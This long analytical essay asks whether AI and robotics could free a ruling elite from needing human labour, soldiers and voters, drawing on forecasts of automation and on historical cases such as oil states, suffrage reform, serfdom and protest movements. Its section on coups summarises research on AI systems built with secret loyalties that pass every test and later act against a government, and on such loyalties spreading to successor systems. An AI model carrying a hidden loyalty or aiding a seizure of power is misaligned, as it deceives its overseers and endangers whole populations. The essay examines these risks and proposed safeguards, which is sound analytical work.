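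Clark concludes that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but thinks it cannot yet invent radically new ideas. He sees a more than 60 per cent chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by that month, although people still set the research priorities. An AI-designed successor would still have to run on chips that people had helped to make.

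Lee, who says he does not know the industry well, suspects that machines already do most routine tasks inside chip plants, and that people remain because equipment breaks and somebody with very specific knowledge has to fix it, often at night. A plant's own staff are only a small part of the labour behind a chip. ASML, the Dutch company that supplies the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, buys from roughly 5,000 suppliers. If each supplier had, hypothetically, just 20 employees whom nobody could replace, ASML's machines would depend on 100,000 such people.

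Cotra would like to see a detailed map of the whole chain, listing what people and robots do at each step. Without one, the most that can be said about the other links is roughly this:

| Link | Machines in routine use | Work that people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind farms that run for long periods with nobody on site | Building plants, replacing failed parts, repairing lines after storms |
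| Mining | Driverless trucks in some large open pits | Blasting, repairing trucks and crushers, most underground work |
| Farming | Self-steering tractors, milking robots | Repairs, refilling, picking most soft fruit |
| Logistics | Automated warehouses, driverless taxis in some cities | Most lorry driving, much loading and unloading, crewing ships |
| Maintenance | Sensors that detect faults, four-legged inspection robots | Nearly all repairs |

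Repair appears in almost every row of the table. Driverless trucks still need mechanics, and so do factories that run unattended. FANUC, a Japanese company, has for years used robots to build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time with nobody present. This is routine production rather than a demonstration, and it is the best evidence that a complicated process can run for weeks without people. But the parts come from outside, and people have to enter the factory after a month.

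Machines that could do repairs would therefore remove far more human work than another specialised robot would. Denain and Rivière think that if capable humanoids existed and demand exploded at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The tightest bottleneck is high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production of suitable reducers would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none went to other uses. Making 10 million a year would also take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories.

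Lee expects 10 to 20 years between the first working prototype and 100 million or more robots, which looks somewhat slow. If production reached 5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2033 or 2034, six or seven years after the surge in demand began. This estimate ignores robots that wear out and assumes someone has already built a humanoid good enough to cause the surge.

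The same evidence makes Cotra's view look optimistic. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she said she expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. AI could then use human labour to build robots, and within a year or two it might be able to run the supply chain without that labour. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Her schedule is possible only if robot production is already large by then, or if AI can build factories much faster than people can. Denain and Rivière leave the second possibility out of their estimates.

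### How small an advanced economy can be

The number of people that modern technology requires also limits how small an independent state or elite could be. Few people have tried to estimate a minimum population, and some of those who have were studying voyages to other stars. *World ships* (2020) compares proposals for a founding crew that range from a few hundred people to about 7,500. The low figures are based on hunter-gatherers, who survived for thousands of years in small groups. The high ones are based on the size of natural animal populations and allow for catastrophes, since a lone ship can expect no help. These figures estimate how many people a community needs to survive. They don't include the people needed to build something like a chip plant, because the crew would bring its equipment from Earth.

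The experience of isolated countries suggests that far more people are needed. North Korea, with about 26 million people, has built nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but it depends on China for oil and had a famine in the 1990s after losing Soviet support. The Soviet Union had nearly 300 million people and a huge scientific establishment, but Western export controls limited what it could buy, and its computers, many of them copies of IBM designs, fell years behind Western ones. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips with only 23 million people, but it relies on machines and materials from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

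None of these cases isolates the effect of size, because bad government and poverty also held North Korea and the Soviet Union back. A country that is cut off can also find substitutes. When Japan seized the main rubber plantations in the Second World War, the United States created a synthetic rubber industry. Replacing that single material took four years, with enormous government funding and urgent demand, in a country that already had oil, chemists and factories. Under the American embargo, Cuba instead kept cars from the 1950s on the road for decades. An elite that only wanted to keep its present machines running could do the same for a while, and would need far fewer people than one that had to make new chips.

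AI could considerably lower the minimum population. A small country is short of specialists as well as workers, because each person can master only one or two trades. Suppose modern technology involves 100,000 distinct trades, and each needs five people so that there is always somebody to train a successor. The country would then need half a million specialists, plus the people who feed and teach them. If AI had all of this knowledge, the country could do without most of the specialists and would need only enough people or robots to carry out the AI's instructions. It would still need industrial plants, many of which cannot run efficiently on a small scale.

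Isolated states probably needed more people than an AI-equipped elite would, but their history gives little reason to think that such an elite could already manage with only thousands.

### Evidence that would change the forecasts

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants graphs of how quickly robotic hands are improving and how many humanoid robots factories are making. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. But part of her forecast rests on a different route, in which superintelligent AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves. Robot statistics can't be used to predict progress on that route, and she and Lee disagree about how quickly such an AI could invent radically new technology.

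Lee would mainly watch the cost of humanoid robots and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would persuade him that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre, because people could redesign machines to suit clumsy hands. If robotics advanced quickly but produced few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people will remain essential. Cotra would count any spread of automation through the supply chain as evidence for her forecast, whether or not the robots were humanoid.

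Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast for China this year from 28,000 humanoid robots to 50,000. This may not be the rapid rise that Lee described, because Lee had in mind robots that were cheap and reliable enough to be worth using, and many of those shipped in 2026 went to training centres and laboratories. Repeat orders from factories that receive no subsidy would be better evidence, as would published figures for the hours a robot works between repairs.

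The share of humanoids able to do production work may be the most useful single number. If it rose from Zhu's figure of 5 per cent to half by 2029 while output kept doubling, Lee's minimum of twenty years would be hard to defend. If it stayed near 5 per cent, Cotra's ten-year timeline would look unlikely to be met using robots.

Strikes, epidemics and evacuations could test the other links in the supply chain, because they show how far output falls when staff are absent. If a chip plant or a mine kept producing for a month with nobody on site and repaired its own breakdowns, that would be strong evidence that AI production was approaching adequacy.

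## What history shows about being needed and having a voice

No ruler has ever managed without human labour. But some have been able to do without their subjects' taxes, some have come to need fewer soldiers or tenants, and others have suddenly needed people much more. If rulers share power with the people they need, political rights should have expanded and contracted with that need.

### Income from the ground

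Oil provides the largest body of evidence, because it can earn a government a lot of money while employing very few people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. Greater reliance on oil exports predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for income, the earlier regime, the Muslim share of the population and OECD membership. The predicted score was 1.5 points lower when oil exports came to about 45 per cent of GDP, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, and 2.1 points lower for the same reliance on other minerals.

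Exports of food and other crops did not harm democracy in this way. The theory of the rentier state predicts this, since farming employs many people and leaves less for a government to capture. Yet lower taxes seem to explain only a small part of oil's effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Governments may also use oil money to buy support or pay for internal security, and an economy based on oil may change society less than one based on industry.

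Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. This is a serious weakness, because oil states may differ from others for older reasons unrelated to oil. Treating the Arabian Peninsula as a special case also shrank the estimated effect by about 60 per cent.

Haber and Menaldo made this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. Of the 53 countries they studied that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 had no clear pattern.

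In the main reply, *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data. They pointed out that no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and that foreign companies kept most of the profits for decades afterwards. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Until 1980, oil producers and countries without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate, but after that the countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of the producers. The oil states also became more democratic, so oil looks harmless when each state is compared only with its own past, but the rest of the world became democratic to a much greater extent.

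This is a good answer to the claim that oil has no effect, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. An extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause.

If oil income keeps rulers in power, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, and protests and competitive elections became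 more common. Countries whose production peaked after 1980 had been falling steadily behind countries without oil on democracy. After the peak this mostly stopped, but they remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

Other researchers doubt that oil generally hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of political freedom. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner (2021) argue that scholars have mistaken particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. The evidence probably supports a more modest claim, that since the 1970s oil has helped some autocrats resist pressure for democracy.

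The Gulf monarchies also show that the people whose work is needed most are not always the ones treated best. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work and have almost no political rights. Citizens, whose work matters much less, receive free schooling, health care and well-paid government jobs, but have little say in how they are governed. Family ties and a sense of obligation may explain some of this generosity, and fear of revolt probably explains some too. As uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending. In the bargaining model, fear of revolt also gives an actor with productive but not coercive sufficiency a reason to pay.

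### Institutions that came first

Norway was a full democracy long before it found oil, and VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* identifies this as the clear difference between it and Iran, Libya or Venezuela. Norwegians already had parties, courts and a civil service that could argue over the money. According to one line of research, described in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, resource income strengthens whatever regime is already in place. If so, oil would have helped keep Norway democratic, just as it helped keep Saudi Arabia a monarchy.

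Botswana is a more surprising case. When the British left in 1966, it had 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates. The following year, prospectors found diamonds, which eventually accounted for about 40 per cent of output. Botswana held regular elections, avoided civil war and grew by 7.7 per cent a year between 1965 and 1998, faster than any other country.

In *An African Success Story*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) trace this largely to institutions that predate the diamonds. The Tswana tribes had customs that limited the power of chiefs and let ordinary members take part in decisions, and British rule was too light to destroy them. After independence, chiefs and cattle owners held political power and wanted secure property for themselves. The diamonds then brought in so much money that no important group wanted to risk a fight. Acemoglu and colleagues call this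 explanation a conjecture that they cannot test statistically, and they also credit the decisions of the first two presidents.

They note that the government treated minorities such as the San quite ruthlessly, so the older institutions did not protect everyone. One party won every election for decades until 2024, when it won only four of 61 constituencies, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Botswana's election shock*. The president conceded before the final results were out. Benza (2024), in *Botswana voters kick out ruling party of nearly six decades*, links the defeat to economic stagnation after the diamond trade declined. Botswana's elections could therefore remove a government, but nobody knows whether they would have done so while diamond income was still growing.

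Two countries could be lucky exceptions. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, looked for a wider pattern among 42 resource-rich countries. Countries with more resources grew more slowly in the half of the sample with weaker institutions, while resources made no clear difference in the other half. The study measures economic growth, so it cannot show what happened to political rights, but its model explains why institutions might cope with some resource income and fail with more.

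In the model, people with talent for business can either produce things or spend their time trying to grab resource income. The quality of institutions is the share of that income a producer receives compared with a grabber, so it is 0 when grabbers take everything and 1 when grabbing brings no advantage. If *R* is resource income and *P* is the profit that everyone could make by producing, the lowest quality at which nobody turns to grabbing is

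*R* / (*R* + *P*)

If *R* is 20 and *P* is 80, a quality of 0.2 is enough. If *R* is 80 and *P* is 20, the country needs 0.8. As *R* outgrows *P*, the required quality approaches 1. (These numbers are invented.)

By this reasoning, Norway's institutions faced a fairly easy test, because oil and gas exports were 13 per cent of its GDP in 1995, compared with 46 per cent for Kuwait. Botswana, where mineral exports were 35 per cent, is better evidence that institutions can withstand a large windfall. An economy that got nearly all its income from machines would need far better institutions than Norway or Botswana has needed.

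### Why elites extended the vote

The strongest evidence that fear of revolt produced democracy comes from nineteenth-century Europe. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) support their model with the British reform acts, which followed periods of serious unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said he wanted to prevent the need for a revolution. But such remarks are weak evidence by themselves, because politicians who want a reform for other reasons can also cite riots to argue for it.

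Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the idea with data from European countries between 1820 and 1938. Unrest at home is a poor measure of the threat of revolution, because a coming reform can provoke or calm protests. They therefore used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which could alarm a government without being caused by its own plans. Countries were more likely to extend the vote after such events. This design is much better than simply comparing riots with reforms, but revolutions abroad may also have spread democratic ideas, which would have encouraged reform even where nobody feared an uprising.

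More local evidence comes from the Swing riots of 1830, in which English farm workers smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency and found that places with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. The few people who could vote had apparently decided it was safer to let more people vote. The labourers were protesting against machines that took their winter work, so they had some influence over politics just as employers were learning to manage without them.

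Some evidence also supports Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that a constant threat of revolt wins less lasting power than an occasional one. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2018) found that when Russia created local councils in 1864, peasants received fewer seats in districts that had seen more unrest. Landowners might just have wanted to punish troublesome peasants, but the finding at least counts against the idea that more protest always wins more representation.

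A rival account explains reform by competition within the elite. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue that most existing voters could gain from a larger electorate, because it would change what politicians had to offer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government has 100 to spend. It can build sewers worth 1.2 to every voter, or give the money to a bare majority as favours. With 100 voters, 51 of them can receive almost 2 each, so favours win elections. With 1,000 voters, favours for a majority come to only about 0.2 each, so sewers win. An original voter who doesn't know whether he would be among the 51 can expect only 1 on average from favours, so he has a good reason to share the vote and get sewers worth 1.2.

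British towns spent much more on water and sewers as the electorate grew. The Second Reform Act of 1867 also fits this account. The Conservatives defeated a more limited Liberal bill, then passed the act as a minority government, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. But large crowds had demonstrated in London the year before, so supporters of either theory can cite the act as evidence.

Fear of revolution explains votes for women less well. Women won the vote in New Zealand in 1893, when few people can have expected them to overthrow the government. Parties often supported women's suffrage where they hoped to win women's votes, and years of campaigning had persuaded many men that it was just.

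The two accounts have different implications for an elite that no longer needs workers. Automated security could remove its fear of revolt. Rival politicians might still seek new voters, but only where votes already decide who governs. The rich benefited from citywide sewers because they lived in the same cities as the poor and caught the same diseases. Owners who lived apart would have much less reason to improve everyone else's water.

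### Citizens as soldiers

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies become more equal when a larger share of the population serves in the army. Around 1900, after Sweden introduced general conscription, Swedish reformers campaigned under the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was conscripting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

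Taxes provide a better statistical test than these examples. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied inheritance taxes in nineteen countries between 1816 and 2000. Countries that mobilised large armies raised their top rates much more than countries that did not. Extending the vote had little effect. Income taxes followed a similar pattern. The top American rate rose from 7 per cent before the First World War to 77 per cent in 1918.

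Governments at war would have needed money even if soldiers had no leverage, but that does not explain why they took so much of it from the rich. Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to fairness. Many people thought that if poor men had to risk their lives, rich men should give up some of their wealth. Unlike bargaining, this does not require soldiers to threaten anyone. It depends on voters and politicians accepting a moral argument, which still loses its force if nobody has to fight.

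Technology both created and ended the age of mass armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) examines thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways allowed states to move and feed huge armies, and in the late twentieth century precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful. The United States ended conscription in 1973. By 1988 its top income tax rate had fallen to 28 per cent, from 94 per cent near the end of the Second World War. The delay was too long for the smaller army to have been the only cause, and global competition and new economic ideas also contributed.

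No established democracy took the vote away when it stopped needing mass armies. This is limited evidence that rights can outlast the reasons for them, because these governments still needed the same citizens as workers and taxpayers.

Large armies have also served rulers who conceded very little. A state can need people as soldiers and still deny them a vote if it can punish those who refuse to serve. Prussia had conscription for a century, yet its voting system gave the rich far more weight than the poor. The Soviet Union drafted tens of millions of men without allowing a free election. More than a million Indians served in the First World War, and Britain gave India only limited self-government afterwards. Black American veterans of both world wars came home to southern states that prevented most of them from voting until 1965.

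### When workers became scarce

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351, which made the survivors' work much more valuable. In England, Parliament tried in 1351 to hold wages at their old level and to stop labourers leaving their employers, but it failed. Over the following century real wages roughly doubled, and serfdom largely disappeared as lords competed for tenants.

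In much of eastern Europe, lords eventually did the opposite. Between the late fifteenth and the seventeenth century, Polish, Prussian and Russian landowners tied peasants to the land and made them work more days without pay. The economist Evsey Domar suggested in 1970 that scarce labour was a reason for serfdom. When workers are plentiful, competition keeps wages low and lords gain little by forcing anyone to stay.

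A simple calculation shows how this works. Before the plague, suppose a peasant produces 10 and would work for a wage of 6, which leaves the lord 4. Keeping him by force costs 5 for his food and 4 for guards and courts, which leaves the lord only 1. After the plague the peasant produces 20 but can demand 15, because other lords want him. Paying him leaves 5, while force leaves 11. The same scarcity that makes the peasant more valuable makes coercion profitable. (All the numbers are invented.)

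In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) explain that a shortage of workers can either increase or reduce coercion. It raises both what a lord gains from forcing people to work and what those people could get by leaving, and the result depends on how easily they can leave. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie (2017) studied more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in 1757, where peasants were already serfs. Lords demanded more forced labour where there was more land per worker. Escape was difficult, so the shortage of workers gave peasants little bargaining power.

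Evidence from German-speaking central Europe supports the other side. Gingerich and Vogler (2021), in *Pandemics and Political Development*, found that the areas with the highest plague mortality later had more inclusive local government, more equal ownership of land, and fewer votes for the Nazis in the early 1930s. Such a long causal chain is hard to establish, since trade routes carried the plague and may also have shaped politics in other ways.

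The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that population could not explain why east and west diverged, because both had lost people. He pointed instead to the relative strength of lords and peasants. Many western villages had long experience of acting together against their lords, while eastern villages were newer and weaker. Critics have replied that plague mortality may have been lower in parts of the east, and that growing grain exports gave eastern lords a new reason to demand labour. The long delay before serfdom tightened is also hard to reconcile with any explanation that begins with the plague.

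Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a similar pattern held in European colonies, where a dense population attracted harsher institutions because colonists could tax people heavily or force them to work in mines and on plantations. Being needed therefore gave people power only where they could leave or resist. The prospects look poor for a population whose ruler automates security first. Workers received 45 in the bargaining model, but an employer who can guard them cheaply may be able to pay them only what they need to live.

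### Land without its people

In the Scottish Highlands, the same landlords first tried to keep their tenants and later tried to get rid of them. From the late eighteenth century, many landlords moved families out of inland valleys, where sheep farming brought in more rent than they did. At first the landlords wanted to keep these families on the coast to make kelp, the ash of burnt seaweed, which was used in soap and glass. Kelp was profitable but took a lot of labour to produce. Landlords gave tenants plots too small to live on so that they would have to make it. They also supported a law of 1803 that made emigration more expensive. Its official purpose was to protect passengers.

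Kelp prices collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars, when cheaper foreign materials became available again. The wars had also kept up demand for Highland soldiers, whom landlords had recruited by promising land to their families. Within a generation, landlords who had opposed emigration were paying for it. After the potato crop failed in 1846, John Gordon of Cluny sent about 3,000 people, many of them destitute, from his Hebridean islands to Canada, some by force.

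This change of policy is unusually good evidence because the place, the people and the legal system stayed much the same while the value of the tenants' work fell. But it does not show that landlords always behave this way. Some ruined themselves by feeding tenants through the famine, and others could not have afforded to keep them.

The crofters who remained later won legal protection. In the 1880s they refused to pay rent, occupied land and fought police on Skye. Newspapers in the Lowlands and England reported their case sympathetically. Many crofters gained the vote in 1884 and elected several MPs of their own the next year. In 1886 Parliament gave them secure tenancies at rents that a commission would set. Their landlords needed them no more than before, but the crofters lived in a state where other people already had votes and were willing to take their side, and where the government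 was unwilling to crush them.

Settlers in North America wanted land even more than the Highland landlords did, and the people already living there usually had no rights in the settlers' political system. Europeans in the fur trade had needed Native hunters and allies. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how French colonists and the peoples around the Great Lakes adapted to one another's customs because neither side could dominate or do without the other. This mutual adaptation ended by about 1815, when Americans no longer needed the Native peoples as trading partners or feared them as a military power.

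Patrick Wolfe's *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) contrasts how two groups were treated in the United States. Slave owners wanted Black people's labour, so anyone with a Black ancestor tended to count as Black, which enlarged the workforce. Here too, being needed did not bring rights. Settlers wanted Native people's land, so having ancestors from outside the tribe could make a person count as less Native, which reduced the number of people with a claim to it.

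Settlers often bought land from Native Americans by treaty instead of taking it by force, especially in earlier years. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) explain that fighting destroys lives and property on both sides, so both can gain from a deal. Settlers who have to fight for themselves have a strong reason to make one. Anderson and McChesney argue that a permanent federal army, which grew after the war with Mexico in the 1840s, gave settlers less reason to make deals because taxpayers elsewhere paid for much of the fighting. Battles became more common and treaties rarer.

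Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to settlers, they are sure to win a war for it, and the war would cost them 40. They would pay up to 40 to avoid fighting, so if the tribe will accept any price above 10, the two sides can agree. If the army takes over 35 of the cost, the settlers will pay no more than 5 and the two sides can no longer agree, even though the total cost of the war and the settlers' need for the tribe have not changed.

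Many of these treaties were less voluntary than the word "trade" suggests. The terms depended on what each side could expect from a war, and tribes often signed after losing one or under threat of another. Officials also broke agreements that became inconvenient. By 1832 the Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and a favourable Supreme Court ruling, but nobody with the power to enforce their legal rights was willing to do so. Federal troops forced them out in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 people died.

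### How far the cases carry over

The Highland landlords could spare their tenants, but they needed shepherds, and workers in distant mills to buy the wool. The Gulf monarchies import the workers they need. The United States government did not need the Cherokee, but it needed the votes of other citizens. Many of those citizens opposed the removal, and the House of Representatives approved it by only a few votes. Each of these elites depended on a large population that could sometimes defend the people the elite wished to abandon. An elite with full productive and coercive sufficiency would not depend on any such population.

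Most of the people in these cases also had few rights to begin with, so the evidence is more useful for understanding who gains a voice than who loses one. The oil studies mainly examine whether autocracies become democratic, and in the model Ross uses, a new oil field does much less damage to democracy in a rich country than in a poor one. Venezuela is a partial exception. It had been a democracy since 1958, but in the 2000s its elected government used high oil revenues to reward supporters while it weakened the courts and the opposition. Its democracy was younger than Norway's and its economy much more dependent on oil, so we can't tell from Venezuela what would happen in a country that had older institutions and no longer needed its people's work.

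People displaced in the past could often move to places where their work was needed, which people in a fully automated world could not do. Many Highlanders found work in Glasgow's factories or on farms in Canada, where land was plentiful because settlers had taken it from others.

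## Whether force can be automated, and who would control it

Rulers have always depended on other people to use force for them. Highland landlords needed constables to evict their tenants, and the United States government needed troops to march the Cherokee west. People in these roles can refuse an order, change sides or take power themselves.

In October 2025, young people in Madagascar were protesting about power and water cuts when an army unit refused to fire on them and joined them. The president fled, and one of the unit's colonels became head of state. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, members of parliament managed to vote against the decree, and martial law ended after about six hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April and credited this outcome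 partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

### When soldiers refuse

Large-scale refusals by security forces seem to help uprisings succeed. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to change a government, end an occupation or secede. They counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, which excludes routine individual desertion. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, defections more than quadrupled the odds of success. On that estimate, a campaign otherwise twice as likely to fail as to succeed would become about twice as likely to succeed as to fail.

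Some of this may be reverse causation, since soldiers have good reason to abandon a government they expect to fall. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to the end of each campaign, and call their causal claims tentative.

Security forces defected in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones, so nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won while the security forces mostly obeyed. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and officials can withdraw their support even when soldiers do not, as in many of the revolutions of 1989. Robot soldiers would not protect a ruler from that kind of refusal while the ruler still needed clerks, engineers and power-station staff.

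Critics have challenged the project's best-known result, that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones (53 per cent against 26). In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reran the main statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's book (2011). In three of the eight models, Chenoweth and Stephan had marked nonviolence as highly significant when it was significant only in combination with the number of participants. Dworschak also points out that historians can easily overlook a failed peaceful campaign, because it leaves behind neither a new government nor many dead. On average, adding just one such failure to the data was enough to overturn the main findings.

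Crabtree and Holbein (2026) conclude in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the book misreported some results and that the data give no clear basis for claiming a large advantage for nonviolence, although they do not claim that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists an August working paper in which they defend the evidence as surprisingly strong. The dispute is about whether peaceful methods work better than violent ones, and much less about whether soldiers' loyalty matters. If the missing campaigns failed because loyal troops crushed them, including them would make loyalty look more important.

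Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more common in violent campaigns. A machine that fired whenever its operator told it to would therefore remove the kind of disloyalty that unarmed crowds have mostly relied on. No statistics can yet confirm this. The data in Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2026), *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013*, cover a period when no government could replace its riot police with robots.

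Governments have been getting better at surviving protest even without automated forces. Chenoweth and Shay report in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen since 2001, though they also find that minor violence by protesters has become more common, which may have hurt the campaigns. Many rulers reduce the risk of defection by putting relatives or members of their own ethnic group in command, or by splitting their forces into units that watch one another, but they still have to keep thousands of armed people content.

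### The end of People Power

The economist Noah Smith (2014), in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, expects drones to solve this problem for rulers. He argues that guns gave ordinary people power because they were cheap and a farmer could learn to use one in two weeks. Military success then came to depend on motivating large numbers of people rather than winning the loyalty of a few highly trained nobles. Even Stalin and Mao had to win some popular support, and guerrillas with rifles could still wear down a much richer army.

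This would end when autonomous drones became cheaper than infantry at any scale. In the Quartz version of *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, Smith worries about what would happen if this coincided with mass unemployment. Paying the unemployed would require taxing the rich, who could refuse if they owned robot armies. He imagines the rich in walled settlements, while drones keep everyone else off the farms and mines. That would also stop excluded people from supporting themselves through a parallel economy. He notes that Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran already spend heavily on preventing revolt, and asks what they would do if repression became cheap.

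The historical evidence for Smith's argument is weak. Muskets were the standard infantry weapon in Europe by the late seventeenth century, but for another hundred years they mainly served absolute monarchs. Even service in the mass armies that came later often won soldiers few rights. Smith admits that the printing press, capitalism or the sailing ship may have done more than the gun to free people. But his main claim does not depend on how people first gained their rights. If soldiers' reluctance helps restrain rulers, then replacing soldiers removes that restraint.

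Drones have become central to war, and by most estimates they now cause the majority of casualties in Ukraine. Smith wrote in Asia Times' *The future of war is the future of society* (2025) that events had borne out his predictions spectacularly. But people still fly nearly all of these drones, so the prediction that matters most for popular power, that armies would need hardly any people, has not been borne out.

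### Coups with very few people

A small group might be able to seize power before a complete robot army exists. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, do this in an established democracy. They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that pass every test and then act against the government after the army has deployed them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its advantage in hacking, planning and weapons design to accumulate power until they were ready to take over.

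Using fewer people makes a plot much easier to keep secret. Suppose a coup requires 1,000 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it (invented numbers, as in the other examples). If they act independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. With 20 people, it is 82 per cent. In reality, people influence one another, so the first figure is probably too low, but the gap between the two would still be very large.

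Secret loyalties are the most worrying of the three because they could outlast the people who introduced them. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies write and enforce rules against using AI for coups, have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent bodies. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier and prevent any small group from controlling enough military AI to seize power.

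One proposal is to build military AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup. This could restore the check that soldiers now provide when they can refuse orders, and perhaps strengthen it, since every copy would refuse and none would give in to fear or bribery. But anyone who can retrain the system can remove the refusal, so the safeguard depends on dividing control over training and updates among people who would object to such a change. There is also no reliable test yet for whether a skilled developer has secretly made the system loyal to a particular person or group.

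A successful coup would not make its leaders self-sufficient. They would need to control force for only a few days, until officials and other officers accepted the result, but they would still need people to run the economy afterward. In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, nationalist troops took Berlin and the German government fled. The plotters had enough guns, but the unions called a general strike and many civil servants refused to cooperate. The plotters could not make the city function, and the coup collapsed within days.

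Robot soldiers might have changed that outcome, since they could have guarded the power stations and threatened the strikers. But they could not have run the stations, so the new rulers would still have had to bargain with the people who did. A coup becomes more dangerous to the population if the new rulers use their control to automate production too, while nobody can vote them out or overthrow them.

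### The people behind the machines

Current drones require many people. The US Air Force once estimated that keeping a single Predator drone in the air around the clock took about 168 people, including pilots, mechanics and video analysts. The small drones that dominate the war in Ukraine are far cheaper, but a crew of two to four people commonly operates one at a time. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025 with 117 drones hidden in lorries, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that it had used as many operators as drones.

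Software is starting to reduce these numbers. Many drones can now lock onto a target and fly the last stretch on their own, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit using swarm software from the company Swarmer used a crew of three for missions that would otherwise have taken nine people.

An elite that wanted to keep 1,000 drones in the air at all times would need 168,000 people at the Predator's ratio of 168 per drone. If one operator could supervise ten drones, it would need 100 operators on duty, and about 420 to cover every hour of the week. The elite could recruit 420 people as insiders. But it would also need mechanics, as well as the factories and mines that drones depend on, like any other machine. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024 but relied heavily on motors, batteries and magnets from China.

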